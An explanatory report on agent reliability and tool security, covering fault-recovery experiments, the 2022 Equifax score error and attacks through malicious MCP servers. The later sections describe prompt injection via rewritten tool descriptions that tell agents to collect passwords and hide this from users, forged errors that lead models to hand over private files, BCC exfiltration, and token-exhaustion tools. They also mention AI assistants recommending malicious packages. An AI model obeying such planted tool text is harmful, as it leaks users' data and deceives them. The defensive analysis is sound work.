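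If retrying works for some faults and not others, a program can choose the remedy, as Kaynar and colleagues' Monitor does in its advice. Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, build this choice into the orchestrator, the program that directs an agent's model and tools. The orchestrator can retry, switch tools, repair a request that a tool has rejected, fetch out-of-date information again, or check contradictory answers against another source. A fixed budget limits the number of attempts, and a verifier checks the result.

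On 100 simulated tasks with various rates of faults, this approach succeeded in 98.8% of runs. Simple retrying reached 94.5%, and starting again with a new plan reached 93.8%. The advantage was largest when each method had only one recovery attempt:

| Recovery attempts allowed | Retry only | New plan | Remedy chosen by fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.3% | 88.2% | 94.0% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 94.3% | 97.8% |
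| 5 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 100.0% |

Choosing the right remedy therefore matters most when attempts need to be limited, for example because the service is overloaded. But it takes about 3.25 calls per task, including calls to the verifier, compared with 2.24 for simple retrying.

In a separate test, tools returned plausible but wrong values. Methods without a verifier passed on a wrong answer undetected in 13.2% to 17.6% of cases, while the orchestrator with its verifier never did. The orchestrator without the verifier did worst, so the gain came from checking the answer rather than from the choice of remedies.

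These figures come from simulations in which fixed rules replaced the language model. When Babu and Agrawal used a live model on 15 tasks, all three methods succeeded every time, so the test could not show an advantage for any of them. Switching off the verifier led to one fewer success in 30 runs. The verifier's perfect record also covers only errors the researchers planted.

### When nobody knows whether the change happened

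Repeating a lookup is harmless, but repeating a payment may not be. Suppose the benefits office's agent tells the bank to pay a claimant €600 and the request times out. The request may never have reached the bank, or the bank's reply may have been lost after it paid. The agent sees the same error either way. The claimant may receive €1,200 if the agent tries again, or nothing if it doesn't.

*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested this kind of uncertainty on an isolated copy of GitLab, where programmers store files and track issues to fix. The agent had to read some files, check the existing issues, create exactly one new issue, write a report and verify the result. The instructions supplied the exact text, so the test measured the agent's ability to carry out the steps rather than its writing.

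An early set of runs used three older OpenAI models, with and without safeguards on such things as permissions, retries and claims to have finished. Added together, the three models completed the task correctly this often:

| What happened to the agent's request | No safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| It never reached GitLab | 65 of 72 | 37 of 72 |
| GitLab made the change, but the reply got lost | 60 of 72 | 61 of 72 |
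| The same, and the agent's next look showed old data | 13 of 71 | 49 of 72 |

The likely explanation is that agents without safeguards tend to retry. Retrying is right when the request never arrived. If only the reply was lost, an agent can check the list of issues and see that its issue exists. But if the list is out of date, the issue seems to be missing, and retrying creates a duplicate. The safeguards prevented many failures of that kind, but they also left the work undone in many cases where retrying was safe. Some failures had other causes, such as an agent skipping a required step.

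In a later experiment, Gupta told GPT-4o mini that a timeout does not show whether the change took place, and recommended a next step, such as listing the existing issues. Other runs got a neutral reminder to continue. When the request had never arrived, the advice raised the number of correct results from 9 to 20 out of 24. When the reply was lost, it raised the number from 18 to 24, and when the next check also returned old data, from 19 to 22.

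The message may have contained more detail than an agent would get in real use, because the test program received GitLab's reply before hiding it from the agent and could include details of what GitLab had done. If the network loses a reply, those details never reach the agent's side. Gupta removed the issue numbers from the message in 48 runs, and the agent still succeeded in 47, but the message kept other details.

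GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both much newer models, needed no such advice. In similar tests they completed every task that could be completed, except in two Sol runs that a connection failure cut short. So the choice of model can matter a great deal when a fault leaves some way to finish the task. All of these agents also had a program that handled routine retries and restricted risky repeats, and Gupta did not test them without it.

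### When advice makes an agent give up

Advice about recovery can also do harm. Gupta's main study, with 1,944 planned runs on the three older models, compared a list of unfinished steps and instructions with a neutral reminder to take another turn. The advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate by 8.3 percentage points and had no clear effect on the other two models.

In 20 cases, GPT-4o mini succeeded with the neutral reminder but failed with the advice. GitLab had appeared to refuse a request because of too much traffic, and the agent only had to wait one or five seconds. With the advice, it called no further tools and reported the task as incomplete. The advice had ended by telling it to do that if any step remained blocked. That instruction may have caused the failures, but the study can't separate its effect from that of the rest of the advice.

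In separate runs with GPT-6.1 Sol, a stronger model, the advice to admit failure also turned 17 successes into failures during bursts of server errors and produced no new successes. An operator who gives an agent this advice therefore needs to test whether it now gives up on temporary faults.

### How to pay only once

The benefits office can apply the lesson from GPT-4o mini and check whether the first payment went through before it pays again. Its program gets a list of recent payments from the bank. If the €600 payment is listed, the program records it and stops. If it isn't, the office can't be sure the payment failed, because the list may be a few minutes behind or the bank may still be processing the first request. Waiting makes a double payment less likely, but the office may not know how long to wait.

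A request identifier avoids the guesswork:

1. Before the first attempt, the office's program creates an identifier for the payment, such as the claim number and the month, and saves it.
2. The program sends the identifier with the payment request.
3. The bank stores the identifier together with the payment, in one step.
4. If another request arrives with the same identifier, the bank returns the result of the first one and moves no more money.

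Engineers call such a request idempotent, which means sending it several times has the same effect as sending it once. Even if three layers of software turned one call into 64 requests, the claimant would receive only one payment.

This works only if every retry carries the same identifier. Ordinary code should create the identifier rather than the language model, because a model that sees an error may write a new request with a new identifier, which the bank would treat as a second payment. The bank has to store each identifier for longer than the office might keep retrying, and it should reject a known identifier that arrives with a different amount. Any MCP server in between must pass the identifier on. If the server's author left out that field, the bank can't recognize a retry.

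Some services don't accept identifiers. For purchases and other actions that are hard to reverse, Babu and Agrawal recommend stronger checks and possibly confirmation by a person. At the benefits office, an employee could call the bank. If the bank can't answer in time and the case is urgent, it may be better to risk paying twice, since the office can try to recover the extra €600 later.

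## The wrong credit scores Equifax sent out in 2022

Fault-injection tests measure how often a wrong value misleads an agent, but not the effect on people. Equifax, one of the three big US credit reporting companies, sent lenders wrong credit scores for about three weeks in 2022. The case did not involve AI agents, but it shows how one supplier's silent error affects decisions at many other organisations, and how hard those decisions are to put right.

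Equifax keeps records of people's debts and payments and sells them to lenders and insurers. It also sells credit scores, which estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan.

### A date that stopped moving

On 17 March 2022 Equifax changed the code on its Online Model Server, an ageing system that calculated scores. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) later found that the company had put "test code" into live use (*Consent Order*, 2025). The scoring models use "attributes", which are figures worked out from a person's record, such as the age of their oldest account or the number of lenders that checked their credit in the past month. For some models, the server wrongly counted back from a fixed date instead of the current date.

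Suppose the date had stuck at 1 January 2022 and two people applied for loans on 1 April. One opened her only account on 1 January 2021. The account is 15 months old, but the server calculates its age as 12 months, which may lower her score. The other applied to three lenders in March. The server looks for recent credit checks in December instead of March and finds none, so his score may rise. Equifax (2022) pointed out in a statement on 2 August that the credit reports themselves did not change.

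Equifax began investigating "unexpected score values" on 22 March, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024). It fixed part of the problem on 6 April and the rest on 8 April, which is why Equifax's statements give the earlier date and the CFPB gives the later one.

### Altered scores and wrong decisions

| Effect | People |
|---|---|
| Equifax reported an altered score or attribute to someone | About 4 million |
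| Score too low by 10 points or more | Over 600,000 |
| Score too low by 25 points or more | 139,000 |
| May have received worse credit terms | "Thousands" |

The first figure comes from a class action described in Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026), and the others come from the CFPB. In August 2022, Equifax said that fewer than 300,000 people's scores had shifted by 25 points or more. That statement is compatible with the 139,000 figure if Equifax's count includes scores that rose.

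None of these figures show how many people lenders refused or overcharged. In a second statement, on 4 August, Equifax (2022) said "only a small number" of those with altered scores may have received a different decision. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Henry Obtains $485,000 from Equifax* (2024) refers to higher costs for tens of thousands of consumers, based on an estimate that about 51,000 Pennsylvanians had lower scores. Some of them may have got the same terms anyway.

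A lower score changes a decision only if it crosses a cutoff in the lender's rules. Suppose every lender set interest rates by 20-point score bands, and applicants were spread evenly within each band. A 10-point drop would then move half of the people affected into a worse band, so 600,000 drops of at least that size would produce at least 300,000 worse offers. Real lenders also consider income and debts, and many use wider bands, so the true number could be far smaller. Determining it would require the lenders' records.

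A Florida woman alleged that a 130-point error in her credit score led a lender to refuse her a car loan, and that she had to accept another costing $150 a month more, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Florida Woman's Lawsuit Says Equifax Error Made Loan Pricier*. Equifax agreed to settle the class action before any court decided whether the plaintiffs were right.

### Why lenders did not notice

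The server kept responding, its replies had the right format, and a score of 668 looks as plausible as one of 680. Most scores were also correct. Equifax told resellers of its data that about 88% of mortgage scores had not changed and that fewer than 1% had moved by more than 20 points, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022).

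Lenders and applicants would not have discovered the error from later experience either. A lender that wrongly refuses an applicant never learns that the person would have repaid the loan. The applicant knows about the refusal but not what the score should have been.

Equifax began telling lenders around 20 May, six weeks after the full fix. The public learned of the fault on 27 May, when National Mortgage Professional published information from an anonymous industry source. Even Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders across the country, learned of it from Equifax, according to its *Equifax Coding Error* (2022). Somebody may have spotted the odd values in March, since something prompted the investigation, but the Pennsylvania filing does not state whether this was a customer or an Equifax employee.

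### Checks a recipient can make

A completeness count compares the number of items received with the number expected, such as the number of jobs in a claimant's income record. If the supplier states the expected number, this check is the natural defence against shortened replies, which misled agents most often in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment. It would not have caught the wrong scores Equifax sent out, because no data was missing.

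An ordinary time stamp probably wouldn't have revealed the fault either, because it records when the server replied, and the server replied on time. The stuck date was the one Equifax's calculation counted from. If Equifax had sent that date with each score, a lender's program could have compared it with the current date. Customers can ask for this in their contracts. The benefits office, for example, needs to know which month an income figure describes as well as when the register sent it.

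A recipient can also watch for shifts in the overall distribution of values. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2022), three members of Congress cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that one big bank had wrong scores for 18% of applicants, with an average swing of 8 points. If every wrong score was too low, the bank's average score fell by

0.18 × 8 = 1.44 points

Scores differ far more than that from one applicant to the next. If their standard deviation, a measure of the usual spread, is 80 points, the average of n scores has a standard deviation of 80/√n. For the fall to be twice as large as this chance variation, the bank needs

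n = (2 × 80 / 1.44)² ≈ 12,300 applications

A bank with that many applications a day and an alarm set at that level would catch the fall on about half of the days and get a false alarm about one day in twenty. A small lender with 200 applications a week would need more than a year to collect enough scores. Scores that rose would hide part of the fall, and a new advertising campaign could easily move the average by more than a point.

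The same check works much better on the attributes. If 40% of applicants normally have a recent credit check on their record and the fault cuts this to 30%, about 100 applications are enough to detect it. The check would also work well at the benefits office if the income register began to return only each claimant's first job. If one claimant in ten normally has a second job, the chance that 50 claims in a row show none is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The office could stop its agent before the agent had decided most of that day's 500 claims.

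Comparing a score with one from a second source is of limited help, because credit reporting companies hold different records and their scores for the same person often differ. A 10-point error would not stand out, though a 130-point error might.

Using more than one source can still limit the damage. Mortgage lenders commonly use the middle one of three companies' scores. Suppose the other two companies give 690 and 712, and the correct Equifax score is 700. If Equifax sends 670 instead, the middle score falls by only 10 points, from 700 to 690. A car lender that buys only the Equifax score would judge the applicant on a score that is 30 points too low.

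The best check was to compare Equifax's credit reports with its attributes. The reports were still correct, so a lender that bought both could have used them to work out the age of a few applicants' oldest accounts, then compared the results with the attributes. This takes simple arithmetic, whereas recalculating a score requires the scoring company's private formula. The check would have worked only for lenders that received the attributes and knew exactly how Equifax defined them.

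Equifax could have caught the fault more easily than any of its customers, by running the old and new code on the same records before the release. About 12% of scores changed, so a test on 20 randomly chosen records would have had an 8% chance (0.88²⁰) of missing the fault, and a test on 100 records a chance of about three in a million. The CFPB now requires the company to monitor the results of its code changes.

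### Finding the people affected

After the fix, Equifax recalculated the scores from the faulty period and compared them with the ones it had sent. That comparison determines who can claim money under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026). The comparison showed only which scores had changed, so someone still had to match those scores to decisions.

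In *Equifax Coding Issue* (2022), Fannie Mae told lenders that it would use the corrected scores to recalculate its price adjustments for the mortgages it bought. For loans that had not gone through its automated assessment program, lenders had to submit both the original credit report and evidence of the corrected score. They did not have to reconsider the decision to lend, even if the corrected score was below the minimum.

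This procedure could not help applicants whom lenders had rejected, because they had no loan to reprice. According to the members of Congress, some lenders were trying to let these applicants apply again. By then interest rates had risen, so those approved the second time might not have received the terms they would have been offered originally.

To correct its own decisions after such a fault, the benefits office would need to have saved the register's exact reply with each one, along with the time, the outcome and the versions of the model and its instructions. A link to the register isn't enough, because the register will later show the corrected income. With those records, the office can do the following:

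1. Select every decision, including refusals, that used the register during the faulty period.
2. Get the corrected income for each claim.
3. Run each claim again twice, once with the old income and once with the corrected one.
4. Have staff review the claims where the result changes, and contact those claimants.

The run with the old income is necessary because a language model's decision on the same claim may change from one run to the next. Without that run, the office could mistake this variation for an effect of the fault. Repeating both runs a few times would make the comparison more reliable.

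At 500 claims per working day, a three-week fault would affect 7,500 claims. If the corrected income changed 2% of the decisions, staff would have 150 claims to review. They can manage ten extra claims a day, so this would take 15 working days. If the office kept no records and had to reopen all 7,500 by hand, it would need 750 working days, or about three years.

The records also have to last long enough. When Equifax began telling lenders, the oldest wrong scores were about 64 days old and the newest about 42. Deleting records after 30 days would have erased the record of every affected decision. If the office keeps replies for longer, a leak would expose more people's incomes, so it should restrict who can read the replies.

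### Penalties and compensation

Equifax offered to reimburse lenders and insurers that refunded their customers, and dozens gave refunds, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General. This left the lenders to work out which customers they had overcharged. Equifax advised people who suspected a wrong decision to ask their lender, but the members of Congress complained that Equifax had not told the people affected.

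In January 2025 the CFPB imposed a $15 million penalty on Equifax, which consented without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty also covers years of failures in handling disputes and identity theft, so only part of it is for the wrong scores. Equifax also paid $485,000 to settle with Pennsylvania and agreed to pay $725,000 to settle with New York, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*.

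The class settlement is much larger, at $100 million. A judge will consider final approval on 22 January 2027, according to Gibbs Mura's *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action*. Everyone who files a valid claim will receive an equal share, which the plaintiffs estimate at $95 to $280. Because the shares are equal, people don't have to prove what they lost. But someone whose score moved by one point gets as much as someone who lost a loan, and a person paying an extra $150 a month would lose more than the highest estimate within two months.

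### What an agent might have done with a wrong score

An AI agent assessing the loan applications might have questioned some of the values if it had both the credit report and the attributes. It could have noticed, for example, that an account opened 15 months ago appeared as 12 months old. Ordinary code could make the same comparison with less computation, but someone would have to think of writing it.

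An agent that saw only the score would have been much less likely to notice the error. The agents in Kraishan's experiment missed many plausible wrong values, even though the altered numbers were off by at least 20%. An error of 10 points in a score of 700 is only 1.4%. At the false alarm rate in that experiment, the benefits office would also get 134 false alarms a day from 500 sound claims, far more than its staff could review.

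An agent might also make the wrong value seem plausible. If asked to justify a refusal, it could write that the applicant has "only a year of credit history", and an employee checking the file would see that this fits the low score. The explanation would make the decision look better supported without adding any evidence. The lender can reduce this risk by showing the employee the original credit report next to the agent's explanation. It can also run the distribution checks in separate code, since an agent that handles one application at a time cannot see that the values in thousands of others have shifted too.

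## The fake Postmark server of September 2025

In September 2025, some developers connected their agents to a tool that looked like it came from the email company Postmark, but someone outside the company had published it. The tool sent their emails as requested, but also sent a hidden copy of each one to that person.

Postmark delivers emails for other companies. It had written an MCP server that lets agents send email through its service, and had put the code on GitHub under the name postmark-mcp. Many developers install such programs from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Postmark had not published its server there, so the name was free. On 15 September, a developer uploaded a copy of Postmark's code to npm under that name, according to The Hacker News.

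### One added line

The first 15 versions worked properly, according to Koi, the security company that discovered the theft. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added a line of code that blind-copied every email to the author, whose address was hidden from the other recipients.

Suppose the benefits office uses this package to send its decisions. The agent gives the tool a claimant's address, a subject and the text of the letter. The server adds the extra recipient, passes the email to the real Postmark and correctly reports that it was sent. The model is never shown the extra address, so a more capable model would not detect it either.

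The office could have found the copies by comparing the recipients its agent had requested with those in Postmark's delivery log. Koi and Postmark both advised users to check their email logs afterwards. A program that made this comparison every hour would have limited the leak to about an hour's email. Restricting the server's network connections would not have helped, because the copies left through Postmark's service, the only one the server needed to connect to.

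Koi contacted the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm. Existing installations kept working and copying emails until someone uninstalled them.

### How many emails leaked

Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week, a measured figure. It then guesses that a fifth of these were in active use, which gives 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day:

1,500 × 0.2 × (10 to 50) = 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day

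Koi calls this a "guestimate". It has no data to support the 20% or the number of emails, and if only 2% of downloads were in use, the result would be 300 to 1,500 emails a day. Downloads are also a poor measure of how many organisations use a package, since one developer may download it many times and automated scanners also download packages. Koi sells a product that blocks malicious packages, so it gains if readers think the danger is large.

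The weekly download figure can also make the package seem older than it was. The Hacker News gives 1,643 downloads in total, which is only about one week at that rate. Koi describes a tool that had become part of developers' daily work, but the timeline in Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* shows that all the versions appeared within about two days, so the fifteen clean ones were little evidence of a track record. The package had disappeared from npm by 25 September.

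Neither Koi nor Postmark published a count of the stolen emails. Postmark's systems delivered the copies, so the company could probably have counted them from its records.

### Where a server's identity comes from

MCP does not require a server to prove its identity cryptographically, so developers have to judge that identity from several clues. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, points out that trust rests on the server's web address or on the program's location on the user's computer.

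The package name is the weakest sign that a package is official, because npm gives an unused name to whoever asks first. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, found 408 groups of MCP packages on npm whose names differed only in a prefix or suffix such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In 80.6% of the groups, the packages had different maintainers. Most of these maintainers may be honest, but a developer cannot tell from the names which package is official.

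A web domain is better evidence because only one party can hold it at a time. The MCP registry Glama lets people claim a remote server by placing a file on the server's domain. This proves that they control the domain, but an attacker who buys a similar-looking domain can pass the same test.

A certificate lets a program check that it has reached the domain it asked for. The issuer usually checks only who controls the domain, not whether they are honest. The fake Postmark server ran on the user's own computer, so it needed no certificate. Its connection to Postmark would have passed every certificate check because it did go to Postmark.

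An MCP server supplies its own name and tool descriptions, which the model uses to choose a tool. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a malicious server called "official-paypal-server" listed next to the real "paypal-mcp-server". The model may mistake the malicious server for the real one.

An agent may call the wrong tool even when its model chooses the right one. Li and Gao connected two servers that offered a tool with the same name to Cursor, a program for writing code with AI. Cursor always called the tool that came first in its list, whichever one the model had selected. Cursor's developers acknowledged the behaviour and classed it as a functional issue.

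### Registry listings that strangers could take over

Many registries only collect links, though a listing looks like an endorsement. Li and Gao gathered 67,057 servers from six public registries in June and July 2025. Four of the six link to code hosted elsewhere, nearly always on GitHub, and the researchers checked whether the original owners still controlled the linked accounts.

There were 1,379 dead links. For 212 of them, the owner's GitHub account no longer existed and anyone could register its name. An attacker who registered the name could put a malicious server at the old address, and the registry would present it as the original.

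In another 304 cases, the owner had renamed the account. GitHub redirects visitors from the old name to the new one, so the link still worked. If somebody else registers the old name and creates a project with the same name there, the redirect ends and the link leads to that person's code.

These 516 listings are about 1% of the 52,539 in the four registries. Some servers appear in more than one registry, so the number of different servers may be smaller. Li and Gao measured how many listings an attacker could take over, but did not report that anyone had done so.

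The researchers also found nine GitHub access tokens that owners had mistakenly pasted into public setup instructions, and five of the tokens still worked. An attacker with a working token could change the genuine server's code without impersonating anyone. When the researchers checked again, they found only one token, which had expired.

### The cloned Oura health server

Developers also look at how many people have contributed to a project or copied it. Straiker's *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes an attack that faked this evidence. The Oura Ring tracks sleep and other health data, and an engineer at OpenAI had written an MCP server that lets an agent read those data.

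According to Straiker, a security company, the attackers copied the project and used at least five fake GitHub accounts to make the copy look popular. They listed some of these accounts as contributors, left out the original author, and got the server into public registries. The visible source code matched the original, but the download contained an extra file that installed a program for stealing passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

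A developer who carefully read the source code on GitHub would therefore have found nothing wrong. Straiker judged the accounts fake based on their creation dates and activity patterns, which are circumstantial evidence. Straiker's statement that the attack exposed "thousands" of people is not a count of victims.

The same malware later appeared on a much larger scale. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) reports more than 800 malicious GitHub projects posing as MCP servers or as "skills", which are packaged instructions for agents. They appeared more than 600 times in public registries. Island, which also sells security software, measured over 14 million downloads, but that figure covers about 200 projects from the whole operation, many of them unrelated to agents.

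An AI assistant asked to find a server may recommend a malicious one. When Island asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free MCP server for Walmart, both recommended the same malicious project. Given a different request, Claude Code once offered a malicious skill as an alternative to a genuine one and repeated the malicious skill's installation instructions. In other runs, it detected the suspicious contents and refused. Island reports these results as examples, not failure rates.

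### Tool descriptions that changed after three calls

The Oura clone was malicious from its first download, so a thorough inspection then could have caught it. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a server that appeared harmless in a short test. Fogel works for Pillar Security, which found the campaign in August 2026.

The server offered two tools, one to format text and one to summarise it. After a client's third call, the server sent that client new tool descriptions containing instructions for the agent to look for passwords and access keys on the user's computer and to hide this from the user.

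MCP allows a server to change its descriptions while it is running. This has legitimate uses, such as when a user logs in and more tools become available. But the model treats the descriptions as guidance, so a server can give the agent new instructions by rewriting them after a person has approved the server. A reviewer who tried each tool once would have made two calls and seen nothing unusual.

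The attacker tried to spread the server by proposing changes to the settings of other people's software projects on GitHub. One account made 23 proposals in 74 minutes. None had been accepted when Fogel reviewed them, so the case shows that the method works but not that anything was stolen.

A client can detect such a change with a fingerprint, a short value calculated from a text that changes if anyone alters the text. Fogel recommends this and renewed approval. At the benefits office it could work as follows:

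1. When staff approve a server, the office's program saves a fingerprint of each tool's name, description and required inputs.
2. Whenever the server sends its tool list again, the program recalculates the fingerprints before the model sees the text.
3. If one differs, the program withholds the new text and suspends the server.
4. An employee compares the old and new versions and decides whether to approve the change.

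This takes staff time. If the office used 20 servers and each changed a description once a month, someone would have to review about one change every working day. Most would be harmless, and an employee who has approved 100 harmless changes may stop reading new ones. Shen and colleagues list this "consent fatigue" among the threats to MCP.

Fingerprinting descriptions would not have caught the fake Postmark server either, because its author altered the code that sent the emails but did not change the description.

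### Stolen data and false answers

The fake Postmark server and the Oura clone took data, and Deadbugz tried to. An impostor could instead give an agent false answers. For example, a fake identity-checking service could report every claimant as verified. The evidence for such attacks comes mostly from experiments.

Zhao and colleagues built malicious servers for 12 categories of attack and tested them with several agent programs and models. One category covers false tool output, including deliberate disinformation. They describe an investment tool that gives sound analysis for a while and then recommends a stock the attacker has chosen.

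Li and Gao tested forged error messages as a way to steal data. A malicious tool returned a false error about missing information, and the model fetched that information from the user's private files and gave it to the tool. When the attack relied on the agent program's own built-in tools, it worked in at least four of five runs with every combination of program and model. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now old, and five runs are too few for a precise rate.

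*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) studies a "fake world", in which an attacker controls what an agent's tools return. Agents tend to accept this output as fact, and an attacker can also use it to trap them in endless loops.

The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes the nearest real case, in which two servers posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. They installed malware that replaced wallet addresses the user copied with the attackers' own. Those addresses had received about $49,900 by mid-November, according to the security company Apiiro, which did not count victims. People probably sent money to the wrong addresses as a result, but the false data came from malware on their computers rather than from a tool's reply to an agent.

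The lack of a clear real case is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Koi could find the theft from Postmark's users because the code contained an address that did not belong there. A false answer may leave no such trace, especially if it comes from a remote server whose code the customer never sees. But attackers may prefer theft, because stolen passwords are useful to almost any criminal, while a false identity check is useful only to someone who can exploit that particular office.

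The benefits office can test its identity check by submitting an invented person whom the real firm would reject. This would expose an impostor that approves everyone. But a careful impostor could forward all requests to the real firm and change the answer for only ten names. If staff verified a random 1% of claims by another route, they would have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of checking at least one of the ten. Verifying 10% would raise the chance to 65%, but at 500 claims a day that would take 50 checks, and staff can review only 30.

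### What each defence would have caught

No single defence covers all of these cases. The table gives a judgement, made with hindsight, of how well four defences would have worked. The last column covers a genuine service that an attacker has broken into.

| Defence | Fake Postmark server | Oura clone | Deadbugz | Compromised genuine service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only servers that the service's own company publishes | Works | Works, but also blocks the original | Works | Fails |
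| Stay on one fixed version | Works if fixed before 1.0.16 | Fails | Fails | Works if fixed before the attack |
| Wait two weeks before installing anything new | Works | Fails | Works | Works if someone finds the attack in time |
| Require new approval when tool descriptions change | Fails | Fails | Works | Works only if the descriptions change |

The first rule takes little effort to follow. Postmark advises users to avoid any package that claims to come from the company but is missing from its official documentation. But independent developers write many useful servers, including for the Oura Ring, and an office that accepts only official ones has to do without them. Some marketplaces show a badge for verified publishers, so users don't have to check each company's website, but they then depend on the marketplace's check.

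Locking the software to one version protects users from a later malicious update. Many developers take the newest version instead, and Li and Gao note that a common way of starting an MCP server can fetch it every time. A locked version also misses security fixes, so someone has to review updates and move to a newer version from time to time. Customers can't lock the version of a remote server like Deadbugz, because the operator can change the program at any moment.

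Waiting to install new releases would have worked well against the fake Postmark server, which was gone from npm within ten days, but not against the Oura clone, which had been online for about two months when Straiker published its report. Waiting also delays urgent fixes, so an office might install those sooner after a closer review.

A digital signature shows who signed a package and that nobody has altered it since. Postmark's impostor could have signed the fake package under his own identity, so a signature helps only if the user knows whose signature to expect. Even the expected signature doesn't protect the user if an attacker gets into the system that builds the genuine package. OffSeq's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) describes attackers who did this and produced malicious packages with valid signatures. OffSeq advises developers not to treat verified-publisher or signature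 badges as evidence that a package is safe.

An approved list, which Spain's data protection authority also recommends, makes staff choose each server deliberately. The name "postmark-mcp" applies to both the genuine server on GitHub and the fake one on npm, so each entry should record the source, the version and a fingerprint of the code. The office's program can then refuse any server that does not match.

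Asking a person to approve each tool call gives limited protection. The fake cryptocurrency servers started their malware before the agent had called any tool, so there was no call to refuse. A person asked to approve an email sent through the fake Postmark server would have seen the correct recipient and text.

Changes to MCP have only partly helped. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up with the newer rules. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July 2026 revision leaves more enforcement to the developers who use the protocol. Stronger authentication can confirm which server an agent has reached, but not that the server's owner is honest.

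The hardest case is a genuine service that has been trustworthy for years. On 18 May 2026, according to VentureBeat, attackers published a malicious version of Nx Console, a code editor add-on with more than 2.2 million installations. The name, publisher and marketplace listing were all genuine. The malicious version stole access tokens and searched for Claude Code's settings. The real developers removed it within 11 minutes, but anyone who opened a project during that time ran it.

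An operator can still limit what a compromised service could take. The benefits office could email claimants a short notice asking them to log in to read their decision letter, instead of emailing the full decision. A hidden copy of that notice would reveal that the person had a claim, but not their income or the result. Claimants would have an extra step, and the office would need another way to reach those who cannot use the website.

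## Attacks that exhaust an agent through its tools

A hostile tool can do damage by making an agent waste time and money, even if it steals no data and gives no wrong answers. This is a form of denial of service. Flooding a service with traffic is another form, but the agent's operator usually notices a flood quickly because the agent gets no reply. A wasteful tool keeps replying, so the operator may not notice the attack until the bill arrives.

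### Floods against the services that agents use

On 16 May 2026, attackers flooded Sumsub, a company that checks people's identities for other businesses, with requests. IsDown's *DDos attack* (2026), which adds a machine-written summary to Sumsub's own notice, reports 20 to 30 times the usual number and 6.2 hours of disruption. Sumsub blocked the source with help from Cloudflare. IsDown says Sumsub reported another attack two days later.

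Suppose the same happened to the firm that checks identities for the benefits office. If the firm can handle three times its normal traffic, and the attack raises the total to 25 times normal, it can answer only 3/25, or 12%, of requests. An agent that tries four times would get through in about 40% of cases (1 − 0.88⁴). Waiting longer between retries helps when ordinary programs cause the overload, as in the Microsoft outage, but attackers don't slow down to let a service recover. Only the firm and its network suppliers can block them. The office could queue its claims for six hours.

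Gcore's *Multiple Services* (2026) describes a traffic flood against one of the cloud company's data centres on 7 April. The attack made the network unstable, and the incident lasted from 08:00 to 11:53 UTC. Gcore's API and the product it sells to protect customers from such floods were both down for 52 minutes.

A flood of malicious traffic can look like a surge in legitimate use. ChatGPT went down for about 90 minutes on 8 November 2023, after two days of intermittent trouble. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first attributed the trouble to interest in new features, but the company later said the traffic pattern suggested an attack, according to *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI*.

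Automatic defences against attacks can also disrupt legitimate service. On 23 July 2026, failed maintenance at an infrastructure provider disrupted ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI (2026) reported that service began to recover after three and a half hours, but the provider's automatic protection against traffic floods then caused a second wave of disruption. Perhaps the returning traffic resembled an attack. Full recovery took another three hours.

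### A tool that prolongs the work

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, tested an attack from inside the agent's own tools. They took ordinary MCP servers and changed only the text that the model reads. The altered tool withheld its result until the agent had made several more calls, and it prompted the model to write at length in each one. It then returned the genuine result, so the agent could still answer correctly.

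The researchers counted the output tokens that the models produced. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and providers charge for each token that a model reads or writes. The tests covered six models and 464 questions from two standard collections, ToolBench and BFCL, and each question needed only one tool. The agents ran in a simulator, where the tools returned prepared results and could not affect anything outside it.

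The study compared five conditions. These are the results for one model, Mistral Large, on the BFCL questions:

| Condition | Output tokens per question | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Normal tool | 87 | 83.8% |
| Distracting problem added to the user's question | 1,397 | 61.4% |
| The same, repeated over several tool calls | 9,049 | 59.5% |
| Hostile tool, written by hand | 37,937 | 62.4% |
| Hostile tool, refined by automated search | 57,255 | 78.2% |

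For the attacks, a run counts as a success only when the attack took effect and the agent still answered correctly, so the agents may have been right more often than the last column suggests. Across all models and questions, the refined attack's success rate was 2 to 19 percentage points below the normal rate of correct answers.

The distracting problem came from an earlier attack called Overthink. Overthink does less damage because the developer can limit the length of each model reply, here to 16,384 tokens. A hostile tool can get around that limit by making the model reply more times.

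The study's best-known figure, a 658-fold increase in cost, measures output tokens, not money. Mistral Large wrote 57,255 tokens under the refined attack, compared with 87 normally. The ratio is so high mainly because the model normally wrote so little, and 57,255 was the smallest total that the refined attack produced with any model. The largest, 90,298 tokens, was only 95 times normal because that model usually wrote 950.

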